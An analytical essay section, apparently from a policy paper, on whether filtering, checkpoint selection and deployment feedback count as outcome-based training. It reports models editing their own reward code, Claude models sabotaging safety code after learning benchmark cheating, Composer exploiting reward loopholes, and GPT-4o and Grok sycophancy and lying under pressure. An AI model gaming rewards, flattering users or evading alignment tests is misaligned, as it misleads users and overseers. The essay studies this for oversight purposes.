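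McKee-Reid and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on a series of increasingly dishonest tasks, using only attempts that earned a high reward. The training data came from single attempts in one version and from sessions with reflection, a form of search, in the other. Both versions had the same budget of generated text. They then tested each model, without reflection and with one attempt per task, on a task it had never trained on, where it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. Models trained on the search data edited that code in two of three runs, though very rarely. Models trained on single attempts never did, and the researchers stopped two of those three runs early because the models had not progressed far enough.

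The design exaggerates the danger because only cheating earned a high reward on these tasks, so every kept example was cheating. In a real company, most high-reward outputs would be honest. The experiment does show that search can supply examples that ordinary sampling would almost never produce, and that training on the filtered examples can then build some of that behaviour into the model.

### A matched comparison

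The algebra predicts that filtering with fresh samples at every step will have the same effect as reward training, and that a single round will have a weaker effect. The experiments do not yet test this directly. Khalifa and colleagues used filtered fine-tuning before reward training rather than in place of it. They also summarise a 2025 report by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding benchmarks went on to sabotage safety-related code and cooperate with malicious users. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced a spread from reward hacking to wider misbehaviour in a simple open environment, but did not include models that had learned the same hacks from filtered data.

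*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used both supervised training and reinforcement learning, but the supervised runs started from GPT-4o and the reinforcement learning runs from o3-mini. The prompts also came from different versions of the dataset. A difference between the results could therefore come from the starting model or the prompts.

A fair test would start several copies of one model on the same tasks, with a loophole that researchers can detect exactly, as in Countdown-Code. It would need at least four versions:

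- ordinary reward training;
- fine-tuning once on a fixed set of passing attempts;
- fine-tuning on passing attempts, with fresh samples after each small update;
- fine-tuning on the model's own attempts without any filter, to separate the effect of selection from the effect of self-imitation that Africa and Mani found.

Each version should use the same checks and a similar number of sampled attempts. The researchers should compare them at the same pass rate, because reward training may raise the pass rate faster, and a comparison after the same number of steps would mistake faster training for a different kind of effect. They should also repeat each run several times, because Khalifa and colleagues' results differ so much between models that a single pair of runs would prove little.

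The important measurements are of goal-directed behaviour, not the pass rate. One test would use tasks like MONA's, where an early step helps only later, to see whether the model sets up a trick in advance. Another would close the original loophole and open a different one. A model that had only learned a habit would keep trying the old edit, while a model that pursues a passing score would look for another way to pass. Researchers would also need to check what the model does when passing the test and helping the user require different actions.

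If the version with fresh samples behaves like the reward-trained one, a developer could keep the prohibited effect under a limit that covers only rewards by reorganising its training. If only reward training produces models that look for new routes, the case for the narrow definition is much stronger, and regulators could leave filtering to ordinary quality control. I think a mixed result is more likely than either, and the danger would then depend on how often the developer refreshes its samples and how few it keeps.

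## Whether choosing checkpoints by test results counts as training

When the company that makes the coding assistant uses test results to pick the best of 20 checkpoints, it does not change any weights, so the algebra that links filtering to reward training does not apply. A definition should count this choice as training only if choosing between finished models can produce the same habits as training on results.

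### Retrying until a model passes

Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that choosing models by test results is much safer than training on those results. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay on whether developers should train models against signs of misbehaviour, describes his example. A developer has a list of ideas for training a model, and 10% of them produce an aligned model, one with the goals its developer intended. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

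If the developer trains 100 models from this list, 10 are aligned and 90 are not. Nine aligned models and nine misaligned ones pass the test. A developer who discards every failure and tries another idea until one passes therefore has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned model.

Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training. Suppose also that the test is easy to evade, so a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass. Training probably makes that change. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that the model is aligned is still 10%.

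MacDermott compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One stops strangers in the street, asks them to translate a sentence and pays the first who can. The other puts the sentence and the offer on a poster, and the first person to see it looks up the translation.

He doesn't claim that holding back a test is enough. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, discarding failures raises the chance of an aligned model to about 2%. Better testing helps much more. In the original example, adding a second test of the same quality, whose mistakes are independent of the first test's, would raise the chance from 50% to 90%, although the developer would need an average of about 11 attempts instead of 5.6.

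The example also assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that 20% of the ideas work and a 50% chance that none do. The average success rate is still 10%. A developer who retries until a model passes gets an aligned model 69% of the time in the first case and never in the second, or about 35% of the time overall. A long run of failures should also make the developer suspect that none of the ideas work and that the next model to pass will be misaligned.

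### The reply, and what developers do after a failure

A published reply to MacDermott rejects the idea that training signals and validation signals are separate kinds of thing. Ordinary training already rewards many things that correlate with being aligned, such as answers that human judges approve of. By Bayes' rule, whatever the developer does,

odds that a passing model is aligned = odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass).

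Training against a test can make the test less informative but raise the odds that a model is aligned before it is tested. In MacDermott's example, training that makes the test useless would still break even by raising the share of aligned models from 10% to 50%. According to the reply, this could happen if a model's values settle early, while it is still too weak to fake the test. Another argument in the reply is that if a training run costs $10 billion, a company may throw away a few models but not a hundred.

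The same formula shows what happens when developers use each result to choose the next attempt. MacDermott acknowledges that they do this and usually want the highest score, not just a pass. He still thinks most of validation is closer to trying things at random than to gradient descent.

When a model fails a test, the developer may learn about its training ideas or about the test. Suppose it learns which ideas are bad, and the share of good ones rises from 10% to 20%. A passing model is then aligned 69% of the time. Suppose instead it learns what makes a model pass, and the share of misaligned models that pass rises from 10% to 50%. A passing model is then aligned 17% of the time. If 90% of misaligned models pass, they pass as often as aligned ones, and the test is as worthless as if the developer had trained against it. The developer may not be able to tell which it has learned, because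 more models pass in both cases.

MacDermott's argument therefore holds up well when a developer uses a pass-or-fail test a few times on models that really differ. It weakens as the number of attempts grows, and weakens further if the engineers see which questions the model failed. The 2026 essay adds that the odds on the next attempt depend on how far back the developer rolls the training run, since returning to last week's checkpoint gives a model much like the one that failed. The essay also says that keeping a test out of training is a matter of degree, because a held-back test with the same blind spots as a training signal provides little new information.

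### One choice among 20, and twelve in a row

Choosing one of 20 checkpoints by test results provides at most log₂(20), or about 4.3, bits of information, so it can make the chosen checkpoint at most 20 times as likely to have a rare trait. If a bad habit occurs in one checkpoint in 10,000, the chosen checkpoint will have it at most one time in 500.

Suppose the company repeats the process every month, training 20 new variants of the last winner and keeping the best. Twelve rounds can supply up to 52 bits, although the company has tested only 240 models. A single choice among 240 models would supply at most 7.9 bits, and it would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ candidates to get 52 bits that way. Starting each round from the last winner therefore allows far stronger selection for the same amount of testing, and the limit on rare traits is no longer useful.

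Filtering 10,000 transcripts can supply 33,000 bits of selection, while choosing among 20 checkpoints supplies only 4.3. This doesn't show that choosing a checkpoint is thousands of times weaker, because the bits measure different things. For a transcript, they measure how unusual the answer was among those the model might have given to the same prompt, and for a checkpoint, how unusual the model is among those the developer happened to make. Choosing among 20 nearly identical checkpoints changes almost nothing. But if 19 are honest and one has learned to rewrite its tests, choosing by test results can give every customer a model that cheats on every request.

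The number of bits of selection limits the chance of ending up with an unusual checkpoint, but not how unusual that checkpoint can be. To compare checkpoint selection fairly with channels such as data filtering and deployment feedback, researchers would have to give the chosen checkpoint and a randomly picked one the same prompts and measure how much their answers differ.

### Training by ranking alone

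Recent experiments show that ranking whole models can achieve much of what reward training does. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made thousands of copies of pretrained language models, adding random noise to each copy's weights. They scored the copies on a small set of tasks, kept the best 50 and had those 50 vote on every answer. This method uses no gradients or sequential updates. With 5,000 copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, it was competitive with GRPO, a standard reward-training algorithm, on an arithmetic puzzle. Across models of up to 8 billion parameters and tasks in mathematics, code, writing and chemistry, it mostly matched or beat the standard methods for the same amount of training computation.

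It works because good variants are common near a large pretrained model. Gan and Isola define the solution density as the probability that a random change ε improves a model's score s by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where θ stands for the original weights. They measured it in models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that it rises with size. In small models, good variants are so rare that a developer needs gradient descent to find them. A regulator therefore can't assume that choosing among variants will remain a weak method as models grow. The improved variants were also specialists. A change that helped most with one task tended to hurt others, so a developer who ranks models on a single benchmark may change behaviour that the benchmark does not measure.

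Some of the improvement came from better answer formatting, and much of it came from voting among copies of the model. On a set of grade-school math problems, 50 voting copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 76.4%, while the best single copy scored 67.9%. Picking one copy out of 5,000 supplies at most 12.3 bits of information, while picking 50 of them supplies up to about 400 bits.

Under the narrow definition, a small difference in how a developer uses scores could decide whether a method counts as training. Evolution strategies, an older technique, also begin by scoring random changes to the weights. The algorithm then averages the changes, counting those that scored well more heavily, and moves the model in that direction, which is plainly a weight update driven by scores. If the developer instead uses the same 5,000 scores to keep the top copies, a company lawyer could argue that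 random noise changed the weights and that the scores only chose between finished models.

Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, moved one step closer to training by using each score to decide which variant to try next. A statistical model predicted how well untested variants would do, and the search tried those whose predicted scores were high or very uncertain. This makes the method hard to describe as trying things at random. With 200 variants, it matched or slightly beat random search with 1,000 in most settings. The advantage was clearest for the smallest model on the arithmetic puzzle, which solved 9.3% of the puzzles after the guided search and 6.8% after the random one. Most of the other differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The results are preliminary and cover models of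 at most 3 billion parameters.

### What reuse does to a test

A model's score on a finite test depends partly on luck. If its true accuracy is 80% and the test has 200 questions, its score is typically off by about 2.8 percentage points. A developer who picks the best of 20 equally good models, whose scores vary independently, will see a top score about 5 points above their true accuracy.

Cendra and colleagues observed this. They scored all 200 variants from one run on the 200 questions that had guided the search (the selection score), on a validation set from the same pool, and on a separate test set. Over the lower three-quarters of the range, the three scores rose together, so the search was finding better models. Above about 80%, the selection score kept climbing to 88%, while validation accuracy stayed at about 79% and test accuracy at about 68%. Luck alone would explain most of the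 gap between the selection and validation scores. If 200 models all had a true accuracy of 79%, the best would be expected to score about 87% on 200 questions. On a harder mathematics benchmark, the guided search got the highest selection scores of any method but scored slightly below the unmodified model on the test set.

If the developer fixes the candidates in advance, the boost that luck gives the best score grows slowly with the number of candidates, roughly as the square root of its logarithm. It can grow much faster if the developer builds new candidates from earlier results. Suppose someone fills in 1,000 answer sheets for a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. The best sheet will score about 55%. If they then reverse every sheet that scored under half and answer each question by majority vote of all the sheets, the combined sheet will score about 79%, although they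 know nothing about the subject and would score about 50% on new questions.

Computer scientists proposed two well-known remedies in 2015. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's Ladder mechanism, for machine-learning competitions, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, so that competitors can't build on small differences due to luck. The reusable holdout, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, compares the same measurement on the training data and the held-out data. If the two figures are close, the analyst sees only the training figure; otherwise, the analyst sees the held-out figure with random noise added.

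Both remedies, like a longer test, protect against luck. When Cendra and colleagues raised the number of selection questions from 200 to 1,000, the worst and the best of their nine runs each improved by about 2.5 points. None of these measures helps against a loophole. If a test accepts programs that rewrite the test file, it will accept them on fresh questions too, and the model that cheats will score higher even when the scores are accurate. The loophole is the larger worry for a limit on outcome-based training, because selection then gives the developer a model that uses it, whereas selecting on luck doesn't improve the model at all.

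### Twenty-seven private variants

Companies already choose between models in this way on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers and each model gets a score based on the votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined data on 2 million of these comparisons and found that some companies tested many unreleased variants on the site and then published the score of only one. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants there, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

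To see how much private testing could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other companies' models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Their simulation of the gain from private testing is less useful because the paper's figures disagree. A summary gives about 100 points from 10 variants, and the main text gives about 50 points from 20.

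Arena, the organisation behind the site, disputes much of this. It says that any company may test as many variants as capacity allows, that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation, and that the difference between the identical copies' scores was within the margin of error. By its own analysis, the best of 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain fades as new users vote. Arena promised that if a company tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

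Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. The two sides' estimates are closer than the argument suggests. The scores of the identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the best of 27 equally good models would look about 22 points better than it is. With more votes, that gap would shrink towards Arena's estimate.

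Arena and its critics dispute whether selection inflates the score, but a definition of training depends more on whether selection changes the model that the public gets. Both sides agree that it can. "Chatbot Arena helps providers identify their best models, and that is a good thing," Arena wrote. Singh and colleagues describe a company that ends development with several candidates, each best at something different, and releases the one with a clear lead on the leaderboard. They couldn't see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they did not show that Meta chose by score.

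Most votes on the site are opinions of answers that nobody has acted on yet, so under the narrow definition they would count as approval rather than outcome signals. The same procedure would work as well with a test suite.

A leaderboard can also supply training data directly, because companies that host a model there receive users' prompts. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a benchmark designed to resemble the site. Arena replied that this benchmark has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it is weak evidence about the live leaderboard. The experiment still bears on what counts as held out, because a company that trains on a test's prompts has used the test in training even if it never looks at its score.

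### Selection over many generations

No public record shows what years of choosing models by safety tests would do. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, April 2026) explores this question with a toy simulation that contains no language models. Each simulated model is a set of beliefs, and each belief has two numbers, its real value to the world and how good it looks on an alignment test. A deceptive belief looks good but has negative value. Models with better test results are more likely to be parents of the next generation.

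In the simulation, the correlation between how good a belief looked and how good it was mattered most. With no correlation, 35% of beliefs ended up deceptive, compared with 25% expected at the start, and with perfect correlation none did. When each generation only copied its parents, the strength of selection made little difference to the final result because the population soon ran out of variety. When random changes were added between generations, stronger selection raised test scores by 38%, while real value fell slightly. Fine-tuning a chosen checkpoint adds variety in much the same way, so the version with random changes is the closest parallel to the company that picks a winner every month.

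In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from three groups, one of them deceptive. When that group supplied 10% of the beliefs at the start, 32% were deceptive at the end. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a belief from the neutral group can also look good and have negative value. When Eicher only replaced test questions to target common deceptive beliefs, real value fell. Real value rose clearly, and deception fell, only when he combined new questions with random changes and a test that became more accurate over time.

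This is one person's model, and its main result follows almost directly from its assumptions, since selecting on a measure that tracks value badly can't improve value much. The simulation represents beliefs as independent numbers, whereas a real model's habits affect one another. It shows that the worry is coherent, but it doesn't estimate how many rounds of selection a real developer could safely run.

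### Measuring, vetoing and ranking

A developer can use the same test in three ways, and a definition should treat them differently.

- Measuring: the developer only reports the score, as in a held-out evaluation, and does not use it even to decide whether to release the model. No selection takes place.
- Vetoing: the developer fixes a pass mark in advance and doesn't release a model that fails.
- Ranking: the developer compares several candidates, keeps the one with the best score, and perhaps builds the next candidates from it.

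A veto, which rejects checkpoints below a pass mark, also selects, but it favors cheating less than choosing the highest scorer does. Suppose 10 of the coding company's 20 checkpoints pass at least 80% of the tests, and one of those 10 gets the top score, 99%, by cheating. If the company releases one of the 10 at random, it has a 10% chance of releasing the cheating one, whereas releasing the highest scorer makes that certain. A pass mark gives no advantage to a model that beats it by a wide margin, and loopholes help most in reaching the highest scores.

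A veto turns into ranking if the developer can retry without limit. In MacDermott's example, 18% of models pass, so passing the test amounts to about 2.5 bits of selection, and a developer that raises the pass mark after every success is ranking models slowly. Whether this counts as training depends on how many candidates the developer tested, whether it set the mark beforehand, and what it changed after each failure. A company that shelves a model after it fails a safety test has not trained on the result, but one that adjusts the training data and tries again nine times has come much closer to doing so, even though both may describe the test as a release check.

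So developers should not use every test in the same way. The 2026 essay recommends training on some signals of good behaviour and saving the rest for evaluation. A commenter in the same debate suggested three tiers: use almost no misalignment detectors in training, use some to choose between models, and keep the best ones only to warn of misalignment. Developers need the last group to check whether the other tests still work.

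Researchers could find where ranking becomes training by adding checkpoint selection to the proposed comparison of filtering and reward training, using the same tasks with a detectable loophole. In the first group, they would select once among 20 variants by test results. In the second, they would repeat the selection for twelve rounds, making each round's variants from the previous winner. The third group would also go through twelve rounds, but with winners picked at random, to measure how much the models drift without selection by test results. The fourth would get ordinary reward training until it matched the second group's pass rate.

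If the twelve-round models cheat no more often than the randomly picked ones, ranking can stay outside the definition. If they cheat as often as the reward-trained models, and look for a new loophole once researchers close the old one, ranking has the effect the definition is meant to limit. Varying the number of rounds would show where the change happens, though the result would probably depend on how different the variants are. Gan and Isola, and Cendra and colleagues, have already built most of the tools for this experiment, but they measured accuracy, not cheating.

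Developers also have logs that outsiders lack, which could show how many candidates they scored before each release, whether they built the next model from the winner, and how far the winner's score fell on fresh questions. A large fall suggests that the developer had been selecting for lucky scores. A small fall doesn't rule out a loophole, because a model that has found one does equally well on fresh questions of the same kind. The check therefore also needs a different kind of test that played no part in the choice.

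## Feedback from deployed models

In an A/B test, a company gives a new version of a model to a small share of its users, leaves the rest on the current version, and compares what the two groups do. If it then releases whichever version did better, it has used the results to choose which model the public gets. A developer can also use deployment feedback in training by turning users' ratings into rewards, retraining every few hours on which suggestions users accept, adding records of users' conversations or work to a training set, or writing new training tasks in response to users' complaints.

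### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained at once that it flattered them. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began moving everyone back to an earlier version, which took about a day.

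OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to an emphasis on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published three days later, gives a fuller explanation. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

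OpenAI has not published the weights it gives these signals, but a hypothetical example shows how a modest change in them could matter. If the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and users' ratings score it 2 points above, training favours the flattering answer once the ratings carry more than half the weight of the primary signal.

The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* reported that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on user signals, according to excerpts posted by ziyunli. The signals were users' choices between two answers, in comparisons that ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these signals were little better at science or reasoning in internal tests. Engineers still kept relying on the signals because users liked the model, although some staff had warned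 that overusing them could make it unsafe.

Before the April release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and A/B tests suggested that users liked the new version. None of the release checks measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

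The company then promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates.

### The version called HH

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, described how OpenAI chose the April version. Engineers made many candidates, narrowed them to a handful using intelligence and safety tests, and ran A/B tests on the finalists. According to four employees, one finalist, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

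The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside that testing, but they give different impressions of how much the company knew.

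For the rollback, OpenAI also had to choose which earlier version to restore. It returned to the March release, known as GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further.

OpenAI's spokesperson defended looking at return visits by saying they show that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are weak evidence of benefit, though people do return to useful products. OpenAI and MIT ran a month-long study of 981 people and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab described this as a correlation, and lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more. Even so, a company that picks versions by how often people return could be favouring a product that serves its most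 troubled users badly. In October 2025, after OpenAI had released a less flattering default model, the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Models that retrain within hours

OpenAI's updates were months apart. Cursor, which makes a code editor, shortened the cycle to hours. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

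0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Training teaches Cursor's model to make a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of being accepted. Each update needs samples from the current model, so Cursor releases every new checkpoint to users and collects their reactions for the next training step. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the reactions takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from no longer showing suggestions that users would have rejected. Programmers may well value that, because rejected suggestions are distracting.

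In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Each cycle takes billions of tokens of user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new checkpoint. If the results show no serious decline, the checkpoint goes to users. In A/B tests, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often.

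Composer also learned to exploit two loopholes during training. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer sent an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example carried no penalty. Cursor closed this loophole by counting invalid commands as failures. The loophole came from a data filter, so even a developer that relies on rewards has to watch what its filters remove. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

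Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are less likely to work on real users than in a simulated test, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. The argument is more convincing for code than for conversation. A programmer who wanted an edit and got a question will notice, but a person told that a poor business idea is brilliant may press the thumbs-up. OpenAI's test group liked HH, and the complaints came only after the full release.

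The newest published case also involves Cursor. In July 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, had trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor, and that this was the first model it had released since acquiring Cursor. SpaceXAI released the successor, Grok 4.6, on 12 August. According to its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company trained the model further on anonymised records of work in Cursor to improve its coding.

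The card does not specify whether SpaceXAI kept only the sessions that went well. Even without such a filter, the records could contain information about results, because programmers keep the suggestions that work and delete the rest. At the same effort setting, Grok 4.6 solved 69.9% of the tasks in Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 66.7% for Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI also ran the additional training for longer and improved its method, so the work records may explain little of the difference.

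### Where the narrow definition draws the line

The narrow definition covers Composer's training but leaves out or struggles with most of the other routes.

| Route | Example | Covered by the narrow definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings become rewards | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in GPT-4o | Only when the user clicked after acting on the answer |
| Retraining on accepted suggestions | Cursor Tab | Probably not, since users accept before running the code |
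| Retraining on reactions to finished edits | Composer | Yes |
| Records of use become training data | Cursor work records in Grok 4.6 | No |
| A/B tests choose the release | HH | No |
| Complaints prompt new training | Fixes for over-eager suggestions in GitHub Copilot | Not the complaint itself, though the new training may use rewards |

The GPT-4o case is awkward for this definition. A log of clicks doesn't show which users had already followed the advice. Most users probably click before following it, and if so, the definition would not cover the reward that OpenAI itself suspected of amplifying the problem. It would not cover the decision to release HH either.

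### What a total ban would stop

A ban on all these routes would have prevented the damage, but it would also have blocked the way OpenAI repaired it. OpenAI read user feedback over the weekend after releasing HH and then replaced the model. In doing so, it used measurements of what happened after the model acted to decide which version people got. Under a rule against this, OpenAI would have had to leave HH in place or justify the rollback from internal tests alone. The automated tests had generally looked good, and OpenAI had already released HH despite the unease of some of its expert testers.

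Smaller fixes also depend on user feedback. Users of GitHub's Copilot assistant complained that the model that suggests a programmer's next edit interrupted them too often, so GitHub added training examples in which the right response was to suggest nothing. Cognition, which makes coding agents, found that an early checkpoint of its SWE-1.6 model overthought problems and checked its own work excessively. According to Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, the company gave the model to a small group of users and planned to adjust its behaviour based on their feedback.

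Developers could hire testers instead, but testers see far fewer situations than users do. Under a total ban, a fault nobody had anticipated, such as a chatbot encouraging a delusion, would stay in the product after users had reported it.

### Correcting a fault or raising a measure

One possible compromise would let developers use deployment feedback to correct a specific fault but not to raise an aggregate measure, such as average rating, acceptance rate or daily return visits. In the GPT-4o episode, for example, it would have let OpenAI use feedback to remove the model's sycophancy but not to train the model to get more thumbs-up clicks.

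Other cases are harder to classify. OpenAI added the thumbs data partly because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the company could have called the new reward a way of finding faults. Cognition said it wanted to "fix rough edges and further push intelligence" during the same preview. GitHub used one set of measurements for both purposes. Its May release, which addressed the complaints about interruptions, reduced the rate at which users saw suggestions by 18.8% and raised the acceptance rate by 23.2%. Over the summer, GitHub tested nearly 30 more candidates, but none was strong enough to replace the May model. In November it released one that showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate.

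The acceptance rate rose, but if it is the share of displayed suggestions that users accept, the total number of accepted suggestions did not change in May and fell by about 4% in November. Users also disagreed about whether the model had been too eager, since some wanted it to suggest edits sooner and more often.

A stricter test would help. It would require the developer to describe the fault in writing so that a reviewer could recognise it in a single transcript, and to explain why it is wrong without citing a usage figure. Sycophancy would pass because OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it, and a reviewer could see it in a conversation about a bad business plan. A low user return rate would fail because no single conversation shows it. The developer should also state in advance how rare the fault must become, since work on a fault can be finished, whereas a company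 can always want a higher return rate.

A determined company could still write "the assistant ends conversations too abruptly" and use the correction to keep people talking. The reviewer would have to judge whether that is a real defect, and could not always tell from the wording alone.

The repair also doesn't need users' reactions as its training signal. For Grok 4.20, xAI (2026) used a language model to judge how severe an undesirable behaviour was in each attempt and lowered the reward accordingly. A developer can learn from complaints that its assistant flatters people, write a description of flattery, and have a judge apply it to new transcripts without seeing any ratings or usage figures. The complaints determine what the judge looks for, but the model isn't rewarded for pleasing the people who complained. This separation seems to me the most useful part of the distinction, because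 an inspector can check it in the code and data.

### Rating an answer or watching what users do

Another possible line would allow developers to train on users' opinions of an answer but not on what users did later. This matches the concern behind Byrnes's distinction. If an assistant earns a reward when a customer returns next week, training can reinforce anything it did in today's conversation that made the customer return, including encouraging dependence. Training on immediate ratings rewards slow influence much less.

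But GPT-4o became sycophantic under a signal based largely on immediate ratings, and this line would have allowed that signal. OpenAI first responded by planning to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily, which the line would forbid. That change might well reduce flattery, since people can come to regret advice that pleased them at the time. It would also create the incentive in the example by Uesato and colleagues, where an assistant learns to change what its users want so that they are easier to satisfy.

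Programming tools provide the best argument for using later behaviour. GitHub originally optimised Copilot's code completions for acceptance, which can favour many short and simple suggestions. It explained in *The road to better completions* that it then began also counting the characters that users accept and keep. A newer model increased the number of these characters by 20%. When someone accepts a suggestion and deletes it two minutes later, the deletion is better information than the acceptance. A rule that allowed developers to use only the first reaction would push them back towards the measure that GitHub found misleading.

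A better distinction is whether the later signal concerns the work or the person. Whether an edit is still in the code an hour later depends mostly on the edit. Daily use of the app reflects a person's habits, and a company can increase it without doing anything useful for them. The distinction is imperfect because a user may keep a bad edit through carelessness or misplaced trust, and training on retained code could reward explanations that discourage checking. That danger grows as tasks get longer. Cursor's researchers expect future agents to work for hours between replies, so that users will judge a completed result instead of a single edit. They welcome this as clearer feedback, but it also means that training can reinforce more steps the user never saw.

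A definition that relied on the timing of the signal would miss sycophancy, the best-documented failure. Timing matters more for a rule against agents that manipulate people over weeks, and that rule should at least cover rewards based on return visits.

### How much release choice changes behaviour

Suppose a company has n candidate versions and releases the one with the best user score. If scores and sycophancy rates both follow bell curves across the candidates, the expected change in sycophancy due to the choice is

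ρ × σ × m(n),

where ρ is the correlation between user score and sycophancy, σ is the standard deviation of sycophancy among the candidates, and m(n) is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard bell curve. This is about 1.16 for 5 candidates and 2.04 for 30. With 5 candidates, a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, choosing by user score raises sycophancy by about 2.9 points. Five releases in a row, each built on the last winner, would raise it by about 15 points if the spread stayed the same and nothing pushed the other way. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year.

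Those inputs are invented because no company has published real ones. The closest public figures come from Grok 4.1. In November 2025, xAI sent early versions to a growing share of live users for two weeks and compared them blind with the existing model. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that users preferred the new model 64.78% of the time. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) includes a test of how often a model abandons its own judgement when a user suggests a wrong answer. Grok 4 did so 7% of the time, and the two versions of Grok 4.1 did so 19% and 23% of the time, even though xAI had trained them to be less sycophantic. The rate of lying under pressure also rose, from 43% to 49% and 46%.

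This looks like the pattern the formula predicts, but we cannot conclude from it that choosing by preference caused the pattern. xAI had also used AI graders to train the model's style and personality, which could have made every candidate more sycophantic before any user saw one. xAI published no results for the versions it did not release.

Researchers would need the user scores and behavioural test results of every candidate that reached an A/B test to separate these causes. The effect of the choice is the winner's sycophancy rate minus the average candidate's, and the effect of training is the average candidate's rate minus the previous release's. One release would be weak evidence, so companies would have to keep these records for perhaps a dozen. The records should include cases where staff overruled the user scores, since OpenAI has promised to overrule them when a model behaves badly.

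Some of the evidence may already exist. If OpenAI kept the handful of candidates that competed with HH, it could run its current sycophancy tests on all of them and compare the results with the 2025 A/B scores. Harms that build up over months, such as dependence, would need a different study in which volunteers use either the winning version or a randomly chosen candidate for several months while researchers survey their wellbeing.

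## How existing rules separate training from evaluation

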